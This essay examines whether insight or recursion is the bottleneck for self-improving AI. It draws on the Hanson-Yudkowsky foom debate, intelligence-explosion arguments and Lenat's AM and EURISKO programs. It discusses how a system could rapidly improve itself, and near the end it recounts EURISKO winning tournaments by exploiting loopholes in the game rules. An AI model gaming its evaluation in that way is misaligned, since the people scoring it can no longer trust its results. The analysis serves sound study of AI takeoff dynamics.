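# Is insight, rather than recursion, the bottleneck for self-improving AI?

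## The claim that insight, not recursion, limits self-improvement

In recursive self-improvement, a system gets better at making itself better. An early attempt was EURISKO, a program that the computer scientist Douglas Lenat built in the 1980s. It worked by rules of thumb that could rewrite one another, including the rules in charge of rewriting. In November 2008 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that this loop was more closed than that of humans or evolution, because people can change what they know but not the circuitry they think with, and natural selection does not redesign itself. EURISKO's progress still stalled. Its changes to itself were either blind, like mutations, or came from simple procedural rules, and too few of them set off further changes. Yudkowsky concluded that the program lacked insight, the abstract knowledge that lets people skip most of a search.

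Yudkowsky made the argument during a long exchange of blog posts with the economist Robin Hanson. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts. They used "foom" to mean one AI improving itself far beyond everything around it within weeks or hours. Yudkowsky thought this was likely to happen at some point. Hanson expected improvements to accumulate gradually across many people and firms.

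Both men were arguing over an idea from the statistician I. J. Good. Good (1962) imagined educating a machine with at least Newton's latent intelligence, teaching it how it was built, and asking it to design a larger and more economical one. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) made this a deduction. An ultraintelligent machine surpasses any human at every intellectual activity, and designing machines is an intellectual activity, so the machine could design better machines. He called the result an "intelligence explosion". But the deduction assumes a machine that already outdoes its designers, so it does not show what happens to a much weaker program with full access to its own rules, such as EURISKO.

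### Search, heuristics and insight

A search space is the set of all candidates a system could consider, such as all possible circuit layouts or all programs up to a certain length. Most search spaces are far too large to check one candidate at a time. *From Grind to Grasp* (Sunehag, 2026), a theoretical paper from Google DeepMind, gives a small example in which a program must find the one correct string of *n* zeros and ones by testing candidates in turn. In the worst case, this takes 2ⁿ tests. Each correct bit supplied in advance halves that number, so λ known bits leave 2ⁿ⁻λ tests. A 20-bit string therefore takes up to 1,048,576 tests with no known bits and up to 1,024 with ten.

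A heuristic is a rule of thumb for choosing which candidates to try, keep or drop. One of EURISKO's was "investigate extreme cases". A good heuristic raises the hit rate, the share of generated candidates that prove useful. But many heuristics are nearly as narrow as knowing ten bits of a particular string, which helps only with that string.

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, defined an insight as a piece of knowledge that makes a whole range of problems easier to solve. His example was calculus, which provides one method for problems about motion or gravity that would otherwise each need a separate trick. He contrasted this with a parable about creatures that evolve arithmetic piecemeal, first acquiring the ability to add 5 to things, then the ability to add 6 to odd numbers, and so on. Eventually the special cases cover nearly everything the creatures meet, so general addition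 would no longer give them any advantage. A search that moves only to neighbouring candidates can get stuck in the same way, with many local successes but no general method.

On the same account, evolution's nearest equivalent to an insight is the ribosome, the cell structure that assembles proteins from genetic instructions. It could make a far wider range of proteins than the cell was using when the ribosome arose, which made a great many later adaptations easier to evolve. Evolution still had to find those adaptations by trial and error, whereas a strong human insight is almost a formula that gives the answer when applied to the problem.

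The evolutionary comparison also limits the claim. Natural selection has no insight in Yudkowsky's sense, yet it produced the human brain. He stressed that the record shows no slowdown. Human brains are only about three times as large as expected for a primate of our body size, and evolution did not need ten times as long for each new step. So a search without insight need not stall. It may only need an enormous number of trials and a reliable way to score candidates, which for natural selection is survival and reproduction. The claim about EURISKO is best read as saying that, without insight, finding the next improvement takes more resources than the system has.

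Self-modification is a system changing its own code, rules or weights, whether or not this makes it better at making further changes. Recursion is a loop in which improvements also improve the system's ability to find more of them. Yudkowsky had in mind a strict form of recursion, in which an AI's work improves the machinery it thinks with. For example, an AI asked to write a better algorithm for storing and retrieving memories could then use it for its own memories. He considered the invention of agriculture, which freed some people to become full-time inventors, a different and weaker kind of loop. Contributors to the forum LessWrong make the same distinction. They describe human progress as self-improvement without recursion, because people still work with the brains of fifty thousand years ago. Hanson doubted that the distinction mattered so much. He replied that earlier kinds of growth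 had also opened up new ways to grow, and that the open question was how closely an AI rewriting itself would resemble them.

EURISKO certainly had self-modification. How much recursion it had is a matter of degree.

### The multiplication factor k

Yudkowsky took his measure of that degree from nuclear physics. In 1942 Enrico Fermi's team at the University of Chicago stacked graphite and uranium into a "pile", the first nuclear reactor. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons; some escape, and others split more atoms. The multiplication factor *k* is the average number of neutrons from one fission that cause another. If *k* is below 1, every chain of fissions dies out. Fermi calculated that the pile would reach *k* = 1 between the 56th and 57th layers. On 2 December, with layer 57 complete and the control rods drawn far enough out, it ran at *k* = 1.0006. The neutron intensity doubled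 every two minutes for 28 minutes, increasing by a factor of about 16,000. At *k* = 0.9994, a single fission would have led to 1/(1 − 0.9994), or about 1,670, fissions in all before the chain died out.

Applied to self-improvement, *k* is the average number (or size) of further improvements that one improvement sets off. The analogy is loose, as Yudkowsky admitted. Discoveries, unlike neutrons, differ from one another and have no common unit. Nobody can apply the same software improvement to the same line of code twice. Insights can lead to further insights, but they do not repeat in a regular cycle. Repeating Newton's route to calculus would not make calculus twice as powerful. In practice, *k* for a self-improving program averages very unequal events, and the argument about EURISKO did not include a measured value.

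A self-optimising compiler shows how a perfectly closed loop can still come to a halt. A compiler translates a program into machine code, and an optimising compiler makes the program faster on the way. Its authors can write it in its own language and run it on itself. Ordinarily that helps once: the compiler gets faster but has the same logic as before, so a second pass produces the same output as the first. Yudkowsky then considered a compiler with so many possible optimisations to check that it always runs out of time. Say the first pass makes it 20% faster. The faster version gets through 20% more optimising in the same time, and if gains are proportional to effort, this adds 20% of 20%, or 4 percentage points, for a total of 24%. The next pass adds 0.8 points, for 24.8%. The speed approaches

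1 + 0.2 + 0.2² + 0.2³ + … = 1/(1 − 0.2) = 1.25

times the original, and there it stays. Yudkowsky called the assumption of proportional gains unrealistic, and a real compiler, which would use up its best optimisations early, would probably do worse. The same formula gives a doubling of speed for *k* = 0.5 and a tenfold gain for *k* = 0.9. All these loops are equally closed. They differ in how much each round yields.

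For a program that searches, that yield depends on how many new candidates an improvement lets it try, how many of them succeed and how much each success is worth. Suppose that one improvement frees enough computing time to try 1,000 more candidates, and that one candidate in 2,000 succeeds. Then *k* is 0.5 and the process dies out. An insight that raises the success rate to one in 500 would lift *k* to 2, and so would four times as much computing power.

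The main weakness in inferring a lack of insight from EURISKO's failure is that a low *k* has several possible causes, and a stall alone does not tell them apart. The program may have had too little computing power. Its evaluator may have passed worthless candidates or rejected good ones. Its representation, the vocabulary and format in which it wrote its rules, may have made useful changes rare. Or it may have known too little about the world, as Lenat concluded. Hanson agreed with Lenat and thought that anyone who ranked EURISKO so highly should take its author's lesson seriously. Yudkowsky replied that statements typed in by hand are not knowledge at all. The two positions overlap somewhat, since an insight is also something a system knows, but Lenat would gather a very large stock of particular facts, while Yudkowsky would look for the algorithms that produce general knowledge.

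### A criterion for recursive gain

Since *k* is so hard to measure, it helps to have a test that compares one version of a system with the next. Sunehag supplies one. A round of improvement shows "positive recursive gain" if it meets two conditions. The old system must have helped to produce the new one, in the sense that altering some part of the old system would have changed the result. And the new system must be able to make a comparable further improvement with less work than the old one needed, or a larger improvement with the same resources. With *w*(*r*) for the least work in which system *r* can achieve an improvement of a given size, using a given amount of outside information, the requirement in its basic form is

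*w*(new system) < *w*(old system).

Recursive self-improvement, on this criterion, requires such gains to continue down a line of systems, each of which helps to build its successor.

The word "comparable" is essential. Sunehag measures each improvement against the system that made it, not against a fixed target, because a fixed target can become easier to reach even when the next improvement of the same size does not. The self-optimising compiler fails because all the rounds after its first 20% gain add only about 4% to its speed in total, so it cannot gain another 20% however many rounds it runs.

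A toy program in the same paper passes this test for a limited number of rounds. It looks up binary words in an unordered catalogue, sorts the entries into groups as it searches, and keeps the groups. Each round lets it find two more words within a fixed budget and takes fewer steps than the round before. Undoing the first division made in a round removes the saving in the next round, which confirms that the saving came from the program's own earlier work. Any chain of this sort must end, because work that starts at *w*₀ steps and falls by at least one step each round can fall at most *w*₀ − 1 times. To go on longer, the system has to move to bigger improvements or draw on different information.

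Development can speed up without meeting the criterion, because more people and machines may take part or share their results better even while each comparable advance requires more total work than the last. Sunehag therefore counts human effort and machine computation separately. If AI systems take over the coding in a laboratory, each advance may require fewer hours from researchers but more computation, and progress will speed up in calendar time either way.

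Yudkowsky (2008), in *Sustained Strong Recursion*, proposed a rougher test in the same spirit. Chip engineers use computers to design new computers, and one of his readers took this to mean that chip progress was already recursive. Yudkowsky asked how much the next generation of chips would be delayed if Intel's engineers had to work on computers from 1998, and how much sooner it would arrive if they had sealed computers from 2018. He did not know the answers, but the same test could be applied to any self-improving system by replacing the improved tool with the old one and measuring how much the rate of further improvement changes.

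### Three readings of the claim

"Insight" can stand for quite different things, and the evidence that would support one of them may count against another.

On the weakest reading, a self-improving system needs some kind of abstraction, meaning knowledge that makes a whole class of later problems easier to solve. This knowledge could take any form, such as an index, a library of procedures or the weights of a neural network. This reading is the closest to Yudkowsky's definition. He did not expect an AI to copy the brain, and remarked that planes produce lift without flapping their wings. Good similarly held that the function of meaning is economy. Sunehag's catalogue program suggests how modest the requirement can be, since even sorted groups of entries help a little with later problems. But this reading risks becoming empty, because if anything that raises the hit rate counts as an insight,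 both successes and stalls confirm the claim. It keeps some content only if the knowledge must carry over to problems on which the system did not acquire it.

A much stronger reading holds that the abstraction must work as human thought does. Yudkowsky sometimes seems to suggest this, as when he called insight "that mysterious thing humans do". Good's paper supports the idea more firmly. He thought that designing an ultraintelligent machine would require a better understanding of the human brain, human thought, or both, and he offered a theory of how groups of neurons embody meaning and memory. But it is hard to say what would count as thinking in a human way, as a result from September 2026 shows. According to Sunehag's summary, OpenAI reported that roughly 10,000 agents had worked for 88 hours and produced about 130 billion tokens of output to prove a long-sought result about the Navier–Stokes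 equations, which describe the flow of fluids. Days before, the mathematician Terence Tao had argued that people mainly solve such problems to gain understanding, and that a solution found inside a closed system with vast computing power would add almost nothing to mathematics. Sunehag judges the proof by whether its ideas make related problems easier to solve, not by how much computation it took. Other researchers had begun to build on it within a day. A system can evidently reach a hard result by a route no human would take, and people can check whether that route also produced an insight by looking for reuse of its ideas.

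The remaining possibility is that the missing ingredient is research taste, the skill of choosing which problems and experiments are worth pursuing before the results are known. Taste differs from abstraction, which makes a given problem easier to solve. A chess engine can use a great deal of abstraction without needing taste, because its task never changes. Yudkowsky did not put his claim in these terms, but his account suggests them when it mentions that Lenat helped EURISKO prune its heuristics. Some of the judgement about what deserved further work was therefore Lenat's. Sunehag comes close to the same idea when he writes that understanding a problem as a whole helps a language model decide "which computations are worth doing". Of the three readings, this one has the least direct support in the original argument, but it may be the most relevant to systems that have absorbed much of what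 people have written and so almost certainly have some abstract knowledge.

### Explosion or limit

Yudkowsky thought that insight and recursion together would be explosive, and that EURISKO had only recursion, so he did not find its example reassuring about AI in the long run. He reasoned from compound interest. If the owner of a bond spends the fixed interest it pays each year, the total paid grows linearly, *y* = *m*·*t*. If the owner buys more bonds with the interest, growth depends on what has already accumulated, d*y*/d*t* = *m*·*y*, and the total grows exponentially. Human knowledge had compounded in this way for centuries while human brains stayed much the same. He argued that if the results fed back into the brain's own design, progress should "either flatline or blow up", because only a very particular law of diminishing returns would produce anything in between. The compiler and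 EURISKO had flatlined, but he expected a system with enough insight to push *k* above 1 to blow up.

Sceptics draw the opposite lesson from the same failure. Perhaps every insight eventually stops producing improvements, as EURISKO's heuristics did, and no added ingredient would keep the process going. Goetz, a commenter in the 2008 discussion, argued that sustained research in a single domain yields logarithmic returns: each equal step forward takes a multiple of the resources that the last one took. An AI that studies how to improve itself is doing this kind of research. A later post, *Why AI may not foom*, makes a simpler argument about software. A program that runs at 25% of the best possible efficiency can double its efficiency only twice. That argument is sound for a program with a fixed task, such as a compiler, but it has little bearing on a program that finds a better way to think.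 The post also acknowledges that the largest gains come from choosing the right general form of algorithm, which is close to what Yudkowsky meant by insight.

Hanson objected that most tools need "thousands of small insights" from a large community of builders and users. Douglas Engelbart, whose team invented the computer mouse and pioneered hypertext, set out in 1962 to build tools that would help his team build better tools. He had the key ideas years before nearly everyone else, but the team did not become radically productive, even at improving its own tools. Hanson compared minds to cities, arguing that no deep theory of cities will suddenly make one city worth far more than all the others, because a city's success depends on getting many details right. Yudkowsky replied that a mouse helps only a little in inventing better computers, so *k* stays below 1. Both explanations fit Engelbart's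 history equally well, so the example can't settle their disagreement over whether minds have a compact theory to be discovered.

The claim that self-improvement must either flatline or explode has also become somewhat less convincing. In *Hard Takeoff*, a post of December 2008, Yudkowsky wrote that jumps, bottlenecks and insights would make the course of recursive self-improvement impossible to predict quantitatively, since recursion magnifies every small irregularity. A commenter reasonably asked how he could then be so sure that a moderate course was unlikely. More recently, *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* points mathematically to a class of growth that is faster than exponential but never reaches infinity in finite time, and gives a central role to the time each loop takes.

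### What each reading predicts

If abstraction of some kind is the bottleneck, systems that make random or rule-bound changes should find that a smaller share of those changes help as the easy improvements run out. More computing power should delay the stall but not change the trend. Systems that store general knowledge should need less computation to solve new problems over time. A program that kept improving for a long time through sheer volume of trials, without gaining any reusable knowledge, would count against this reading. So would a program with plenty of transferable knowledge that stalled because its evaluator was poor.

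The human-likeness reading makes the riskier prediction that systems that work unlike human thought should level off below human performance or depend on people for every general idea. One clear case of a machine that found broadly useful concepts by such a method, and then built on them, would refute it.

If research taste is the bottleneck, results should depend on who picks the problem. Systems should do well where people have set the goal and supplied a trustworthy score, and poorly where the systems must choose what to work on. Better execution alone should then raise *k* only slightly, since the system would be carrying out badly chosen projects faster. A good test would compare runs with and without a person steering, using the same system, evaluator and computing budget.

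## AM, a program that invented mathematical concepts

Lenat's work on automated discovery began with AM, a program he wrote for his doctoral thesis at Stanford in 1976. AM started with simple ideas about sets and lists. From these it arrived at numbers, multiplication, prime numbers and a famous conjecture about primes, but after that its useful discoveries became rare. AM could build new concepts out of earlier ones, but it didn't change the heuristics Lenat had written to guide it, so it was less recursive than its successor, EURISKO.

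### Concepts, tasks and heuristics

AM kept a record for each mathematical concept, with labelled entries such as its definition, known examples and estimated worth. The definition was a piece of code in Lisp, a programming language that John McCarthy based on mathematical ideas about functions. Lenat's 1983 paper *EURISKO* describes this code as a test that returned "true" if a given object belonged to the concept and "false" if it did not.

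AM chose what to do next from an agenda, a prioritized list of tasks such as finding examples of a concept or restricting an operation to special cases. *Traces of AM in Action* (1976), Lenat's annotated record of the program's runs, lists tasks with the reasons for them. AM took the top task, collected the heuristics relevant to it and ran them. New concepts led to new tasks. When even the top remaining task had a low priority, AM ran a separate group of rules that only suggested more tasks.

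Lenat listed 243 heuristics. Some generated new concepts, some looked for examples or regularities, and some rated how interesting a concept was. One rating rule made a concept more interesting if it appeared in several interesting conjectures. Another favoured a concept with a rare and unexpected connection to one that had arisen in a very different way. AM had no opponent to beat and no problem to solve, so these ratings served as its evaluator, and they were based on Lenat's opinions about which mathematics deserves attention.

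Many candidates were still worthless. For example, AM combined a test for equality with insertion into a set. The resulting operation checked whether two objects were equal and then inserted the answer, true or false, into a third. It was legal Lisp but had no mathematical point.

### From sets to Goldbach's conjecture

Haase (1987), in *Discovery Systems*, described AM's best-known chain of discoveries after rebuilding parts of the program at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The chain began with a test that Lenat had supplied for whether two lists are equal. AM relaxed this test to one that is true whenever two lists have the same number of elements.

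A rule called CANONIZE then took both tests and searched for a standard form into which it could convert any list. In Haase's notation, it needed a function *f* such that

same-size(*x*, *y*) if and only if equal(*f*(*x*), *f*(*y*)).

The function AM found replaces every element of a list with the symbol T. For example, the lists (a, b, c) and (p, q, r) both become (T, T, T). AM now had a class of objects that differed only in how many T's they contained. Lenat named this class "Numbers".

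Another heuristic then restricted AM's existing operations to the new class. One of these operations merged two bags, which are collections that may contain the same element more than once. Merging (T, T) with (T, T, T) gives a bag of five T's, so on bags of T's this operation is addition. AM also obtained multiplication, and with it the idea of breaking a number into its divisors.

AM reached the primes through a rule about partial overlaps. If some but not all examples of one concept are also examples of another, the rule defines a new concept for the examples they share. AM found that some numbers' sets of divisors were pairs. The divisors of 7, for instance, are 1 and 7, whereas those of 6 are 1, 2, 3 and 6. AM made a concept of the pairs and looked at which numbers produced them, which are the primes.

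AM then applied the heuristic for restricting operations again, limiting addition to primes. It found that the sums covered the even numbers and proposed that every even number is the sum of two primes. Christian Goldbach had raised essentially this conjecture in 1742, and its modern form applies to even numbers above 2. AM also found a small geometric use for the conjecture. Adding two angles that each measure 0, 1 or a prime number of degrees can give a result within one degree of any angle up to 180 degrees.

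Lenat attached little significance to AM's discovery of arithmetic, because the program had the concept of a bag from the start, and bags are a natural way to represent the inputs to arithmetic. Elementary mathematics had also been explored so thoroughly that a program was unlikely to find anything new there. He even considered whether AM's heuristics looked general only because they were known mathematics in disguise. He did not believe this, but he accepted that AM had done poorly at discovering anything new to people.

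### Why the hit rate was high at first

Lenat later gave much of the credit to Lisp. AM edited small Lisp programs rather than handling mathematical ideas directly. It treated each edited program as the definition of a concept, then looked for examples of it.

His illustration is the concept SetOfSets, meaning a set whose elements are all sets. Leaving out the opening that names the input *s*, its definition was

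`(AND (Apply* (Defn Set) s) (EVERY s (Defn Set)))`

The first part applies the definition of a set to *s*, and the second applies it to every element of *s*. Asked to generalise this concept, AM could put "List" wherever "Set" appeared:

`(AND (Apply* (Defn List) s) (EVERY s (Defn List)))`

The new program recognises a list whose elements are all lists. AM had no mathematical basis for predicting that the substitution would produce a meaningful concept. It created a record for the new concept, with this code as the definition, and might later search for examples and conjectures. In this case, as in many others, the concept was meaningful.

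Blind edits like this one worked so often because common mathematical ideas are short when written in Lisp. There are far fewer short expressions than long ones (20 symbols can form 8,000 strings of three symbols but 64 million of six), so a search through the short ones finds any particular one much sooner. A short definition also has few parts, most of which correspond to something in the mathematics, so changing one usually produces a related idea. When Lenat looked at AM this way, he thought its success appeared "much more like a fluke".

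### Why the hit rate fell

According to Lenat, the definitions of AM's later concepts grew from a couple of lines of code to half a page, and the operators that combined and edited them produced useful results less often. The kind of edit that turns one two-line definition into another is likely to break a half-page program, because other parts of the program depend on the code that changed.

The hit rate could fall steeply as definitions get longer, even if the heuristics get no worse. Suppose a useful variant requires two changes that fit together. A definition with ten replaceable parts has 45 pairs of parts to change, while one with 150 parts has 11,175. If only one pair works in each case, the hit rate for the longer definition is about 250 times lower.

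Lenat described this as a mismatch between AM's operators and its representation. The operators suited two-line pieces of code, but AM stored each definition as a single block, however long it became. He listed four possible remedies. The first was to give AM new operators, though he expected good ones to turn up very rarely. The second was for AM to acquire new heuristics to guide the old operators, which was the aim of EURISKO. The third was to change the vocabulary in which AM wrote its concepts, so that their definitions became short again. The fourth was to have a human expert work alongside the program. Lenat came to regard the last two as the most powerful and warned that even a good set of heuristics might not make up for a serious mismatch.

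The definition of SetOfSets is short because it refers to Set by name instead of spelling out what a set is. If each important new idea were added to the vocabulary, later definitions could stay short even as the mathematics became more advanced.

### Haase's closure condition

Haase (1986) agreed in *Discovery Systems* that representation mattered but thought Lenat's account was incomplete. He pointed out that AM's first definition of multiplication was only one editing step from its starting concepts, and the operation that lists a number's divisors was only five, so an exhaustive search would eventually have found both. In his view, AM's more important achievement was to form concepts such as numbers and primes, which guided its search and made the later discoveries stand out as interesting.

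He therefore described discovery as a cycle. A program examines the concepts it has, forms new ones and adds them to its vocabulary, then starts the next round from the enlarged vocabulary. Haase concluded that this cycle must be closed, meaning that the program's rules for forming concepts must be able to take the concepts they produce as input, or the program gets stuck at one level of sophistication.

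Without this feedback, a discovery program can explore only a limited space. An operator that combines two concepts out of 100 has 100², or 10,000, ordered pairs to combine. If the program keeps all the results, the next round has 10,100², or about 102 million. Closure makes so many concepts possible that a program also needs heuristics to decide which to pursue.

Most of the rules in the chain from numbers to Goldbach's conjecture meet Haase's condition. The overlap rule takes two classes and produces another class, to which it can be applied again. The restriction rule likewise takes an operation and returns an operation. The exception was CANONIZE, which AM used once to get from bags to numbers and which could not be applied to its own result.

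The failure occurred because CANONIZE could recognise only a few relations between lists, those produced by simple changes such as reordering, adding or deleting elements. Its output was a class of bags containing only T's, which had no further structure of the kind CANONIZE could detect. Haase wrote that the rule had made itself obsolete with its first success.

CANONIZE also left out the general idea behind its discovery, which is that "same size" divides all lists into groups, such as those with one element and those with two. AM never recorded these groups as concepts. It produced one token to stand for each group, such as (T, T, T) for all lists of three elements, but kept no explicit link between the token and the group. AM's operations on the tokens behaved like arithmetic, but Lenat had to supply the link by recognising the tokens as numbers.

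Haase designed CYRANO to repair this fault. It defines each group as a concept, such as "all lists with five elements", and stores it in the same format as every other concept. Operations on the old concepts carry over to the new ones. Joining two lists, for instance, becomes adding their sizes. The program can therefore, in principle, divide the groups into further groups, and Haase hoped it would go on to the arithmetic of remainders and to fractions.

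In March 1987 this was still a hope. CYRANO could produce numbers and operations on them, but Haase wrote that it had not advanced far enough to show how a program should choose among new abstractions. His analysis convincingly explains why one of AM's most productive rules worked only once, but it does not show that a program with a closed cycle would keep discovering things, and Haase did not claim that it would. He expected the search to become less efficient as the vocabulary grew, so the program would eventually have to revise its own search methods as well.

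### Disputes over AM's success

All these explanations assume that Lenat's published account matched the program. In *AM*, Ritchie and Hanna (1984) questioned this. They saw AM as an example of a wider fault in artificial intelligence, in which researchers built impressive programs without clearly stating the theory behind them. In the introduction to their paper, which Partridge (1990) reprinted, they warn that a written theory may differ from the program meant to support it. In that case the program's performance is weak evidence about whether the theory is right.

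Lenat agreed with their general point, though he wished they had chosen someone else's program to examine. He also conceded many of the details. He had simplified some rules in the published list, and some section headings did not match how he had stored the rules. Several rules that appeared separately in print were a single large block in the code. Counted that way, AM had about 150 rules, some very big, instead of 243. But he insisted that he had described the control program accurately and that the complications were in the rules.

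These concessions make it harder to tell which rules led to AM's discoveries, but they do not cast doubt on the discoveries themselves. The number of heuristics is also a poor measure of how much AM knew, since Lenat later worked with Woody Bledsoe and Herbert Simon to condense most of the original 243 into 50.

Lenat and Brown's reply, *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, appeared directly after the criticism in the same issue of *Artificial Intelligence*. They focused on representation and asked "where the meaning really resides" in concepts that a program discovers. The bags of T's show why this question matters, since the program produced them but Lenat named them. Their answer explains AM's success better than the heuristics alone do. It also partly supports Ritchie and Hanna, because it credits much of that success to a feature of Lisp that the original theory had not treated as the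 source of AM's power.

In his thesis, Lenat credited AM's heuristics for its success and blamed its decline on its inability to find new ones. He and Brown stressed representation in their paper. In 1987, Lenat and Edward Feigenbaum said the machine had needed "a massive fraction of consensus reality", the everyday knowledge people share. Dietterich (1987), in *Lenat's AM program*, objected that nobody had properly tested any of these explanations. He wrote that researchers still did not understand why AM had worked, more than ten years after it was built.

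His own hypothesis was that AM's operators for creating concepts happened to generate many interesting ones, regardless of the heuristics or the programming language. As evidence he cited Weimin Shen, a student at Carnegie Mellon University, who applied a set of operators by brute force and rediscovered many of AM's concepts, including addition, multiplication, square roots and logarithms. Shen did this without editing the code inside the starting concepts, which counts against the idea that the match between Lisp and mathematics was essential.

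Shen's result fits Haase's analysis quite well. If multiplication and divisors are only a few steps from the starting concepts, brute force can reach them, and AM's early success required less guidance than it seemed to. A search many rounds deeper faces far more combinations, so its success depends on choosing which ones to pursue. However, Shen's list doesn't show how a program could identify which of its results deserve attention. AM had a way to do this, although it came from Lenat's rules.

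Few researchers built on AM afterwards. According to a later paper from the University of Edinburgh, its behaviour proved difficult to replicate or extend, except in Lenat's own work on EURISKO.

### Representation or missing insight

As AM declined, its operators became increasingly mismatched with the form in which it stored concepts. Lenat describes this pattern but doesn't isolate the cause. Longer definitions also tend to be further from the starting concepts, so the hit rate could have fallen just because AM had used up the good ideas nearby. Lenat called his reasoning "admittedly circular", since he had derived his criteria for successful discovery from the same programs he then used those criteria to explain.

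The mismatch could still be a form of missing insight. On the weakest reading of Yudkowsky's claim, numbers were an insight for AM, because once the program had them, it could reach addition, divisors and primes by fairly simple steps. It then lacked a way to keep producing ideas as powerful as numbers. A vocabulary that made its half-page definitions short again would have made many later discoveries easier.

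But a poor representation can also be a separate problem. Dividing a long definition into shorter, labelled pieces makes it easier to edit without adding any mathematical knowledge. The limits of CANONIZE likewise look more like a flaw in one rule's design than evidence about what discovery requires. To help separate these possibilities, researchers could rewrite AM's later concepts by hand as short definitions, leave the heuristics unchanged and run the program again. If the hit rate recovered, AM's rules would have been good enough, and its representation would have been holding them back. If it stayed low, the more likely causes would be weak heuristics, missing knowledge or a lack of good concepts within reach.

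## EURISKO, a program that rewrote its own heuristics

AM could not change its heuristics, so Lenat built EURISKO to find out whether a program could discover new ones. He conceived the project in 1976 and worked on it for about six years. By the end, heuristics were themselves concepts, so a heuristic for modifying concepts could also modify heuristics. Lenat used the program to win two national game tournaments and to design a new kind of circuit component, but it was much less successful at rewriting its own machinery.

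### Splitting the rules into small slots

Lenat first assumed that heuristics would be one more subject for AM to explore, like sets and numbers. He let AM's rules operate on one another, and the results were terrible every time. He later traced this to how he had stored the rules. Each had an IF part with its conditions and a THEN part with its actions, and many of these parts contained more than a page of Lisp code. AM's editing operators had already begun to fail on definitions half a page long.

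Lenat solved this by breaking up the code. EURISKO stored each concept as a "unit" with labelled slots, and a heuristic could have dozens of them. For example, many rules ended by printing a message, so Lenat created a slot called ThenFinallyPrint and moved the printing commands there. The commands could be shorter because the slot's definition covered what they had in common. He did the same for other kinds of test and action until no general IF or THEN slot remained. The average piece of code in a slot fell from 60 lines to 3, and the old operators began to produce a high percentage of useful rules again.

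The shorter code helped, and so did the labels. Code in the slot ThenDefineNewConcepts creates new units, often by copying an existing one with some changes, and should take about ten seconds per unit. An operator that edits this slot has some information about what belongs there. Lenat wrote that this made meaningful changes possible "almost all the time, rather than almost never". He did not publish counts of good and bad rules before and after the change, so the size of the improvement is his impression.

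A fixed set of slots would probably have only postponed the problem, because code would grow long again in each new field. EURISKO therefore had rules for adding slots. One rule proposed splitting any slot with about three times the average number of entries. In chip design, the slot that listed a device's parts sometimes held hundreds of entries, and EURISKO replaced it with separate slots for gates, wires and other kinds of part. On average, it defined one new kind of slot for every seven heuristics it found. Lenat thought adding slots was one of the most important things the program could do in the long run, although it did so rarely.

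Like AM, EURISKO took tasks from a prioritized list, but it kept a separate list for each field and stayed with one field for minutes or even days. Lenat had observed that research tends to slow between bursts of discovery, so a program that changed subject at the first lull would find only superficial results. Each unit had a score from 0 to 1,000 for its usefulness to the program, and the score rose or fell with the unit's record.

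To test a new heuristic, EURISKO might have to create and test a dozen ordinary concepts, so Lenat estimated that it took about ten times as much effort as testing one concept. Many of the program's new concepts also turned out to be equivalent to ones it already had. A new heuristic therefore had to save a great deal of later work to justify the effort of finding it.

### How EURISKO rewrote rule H12

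Lenat followed one rewrite from beginning to end. EURISKO had used a heuristic called H12 many times. Another heuristic was to generalise any operator with a long record of success, so the program added finding more general versions of H12 to its task list.

When EURISKO reached this task, one of the relevant rules examined H12's If-Potentially-Relevant slot. This slot held a quick test that determined whether to run a more careful one, If-Truly-Relevant. The quick test joined its conditions with AND, so they all had to hold. The rule replaced AND with OR, creating a new heuristic, H12′, whose quick test required only one of them.

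H12′ passed the quick test much more often than H12 had. But it passed the careful test no more often, and the quick test took about as long to run as before. The change had achieved nothing, so EURISKO deleted H12′. It then wrote several heuristics that would each have prevented the mistake:

- never replace AND with OR in an IF slot;
- never generalise an If-Potentially-Relevant slot;
- never change the main connective in a slot.

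Most of these were probably wrong or too sweeping. EURISKO gave each only some chance of being followed and kept detailed records of how it performed. The ban on replacing AND with OR eventually became permanent, and so did a variant of the ban on generalising the quick test.

This is recursion on a small scale, because the failure changed how the program would write later rules. But a ban only removes bad candidates. Suppose 5 of every 100 rewrites are useful and a new ban eliminates a tenth of the other 95. The useful share then rises from 5% to about 5.5%. A program would need many such bans, or rules that point towards good rewrites, to raise *k* by much.

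### The Traveller tournaments

EURISKO's best-known success was in Trillion Credit Squadron, a contest based on the science-fiction game *Traveller*. Each player spends a trillion imaginary credits on a fleet of spaceships to fight other fleets. Lenat entered the rules by hand as 146 new units. A ship had about 50 parameters with around ten values each, which gives roughly 10⁵⁰ possible ships, and a fleet could include up to 100 of them. Most battles needed little tactical skill and were decided by the design of the fleets, so EURISKO could score a design by simulating battles.

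EURISKO started from a conventional fleet of 20 large ships that Lenat supplied. It changed the design, ran a battle between two versions and identified how they differed. It then wrote several general rules, each of which would have favoured the winner. After checking these against earlier battles, it designed new fleets to choose among the remaining rules. The design changes were random at first, but the rules soon began to guide them towards more and smaller ships with heavier armour.

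The most general rule was to choose values near an extreme, but not at it. The final fleet had 96 ships, and 75 were of one slow, heavily armoured type with many small weapons. Some of the stranger ships came from accidents. In one simulation, a tiny lifeboat was the only survivor on its side, and the enemy could not hit it however many rounds they fought. EURISKO included such a ship in later fleets and then looked for a ship that could destroy it.

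Lenat won the 1981 tournament easily. In a typical first exchange of fire, the opponent's 20 ships destroyed 15 of his, and his fleet destroyed five of theirs. After four exchanges, he had 46 ships left and the opponent had one. In the final, he pointed out that if he began to lose, he could send forward only the ship that nobody could hit, repair the others behind it and start again. His opponent surrendered without fighting.

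The organisers changed the rules for 1982, and Lenat won again with a fleet of mainly fast, unarmoured ships. He reported that most of EURISKO's general heuristics about the game still held. The rule about near-extremes quickly led to a ship with almost no defence, which was key to the new fleet. This is some evidence that EURISKO's knowledge was reusable, although Lenat did not say how much computing time the second design took.

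Many of the discoveries were loopholes. Under the rules, a hit on a ship's crew reduced the number of people to the next lower power of ten, so EURISKO designed ships that needed a crew of 99 and put 101 people on board. The first hit left 100, which was still enough. Lenat wrote that the program had found unrealistic gaps in the simulation and that little of this would apply to real naval design. He thought EURISKO's lack of common sense had helped, because it had few preconceptions about what a fleet should look like.

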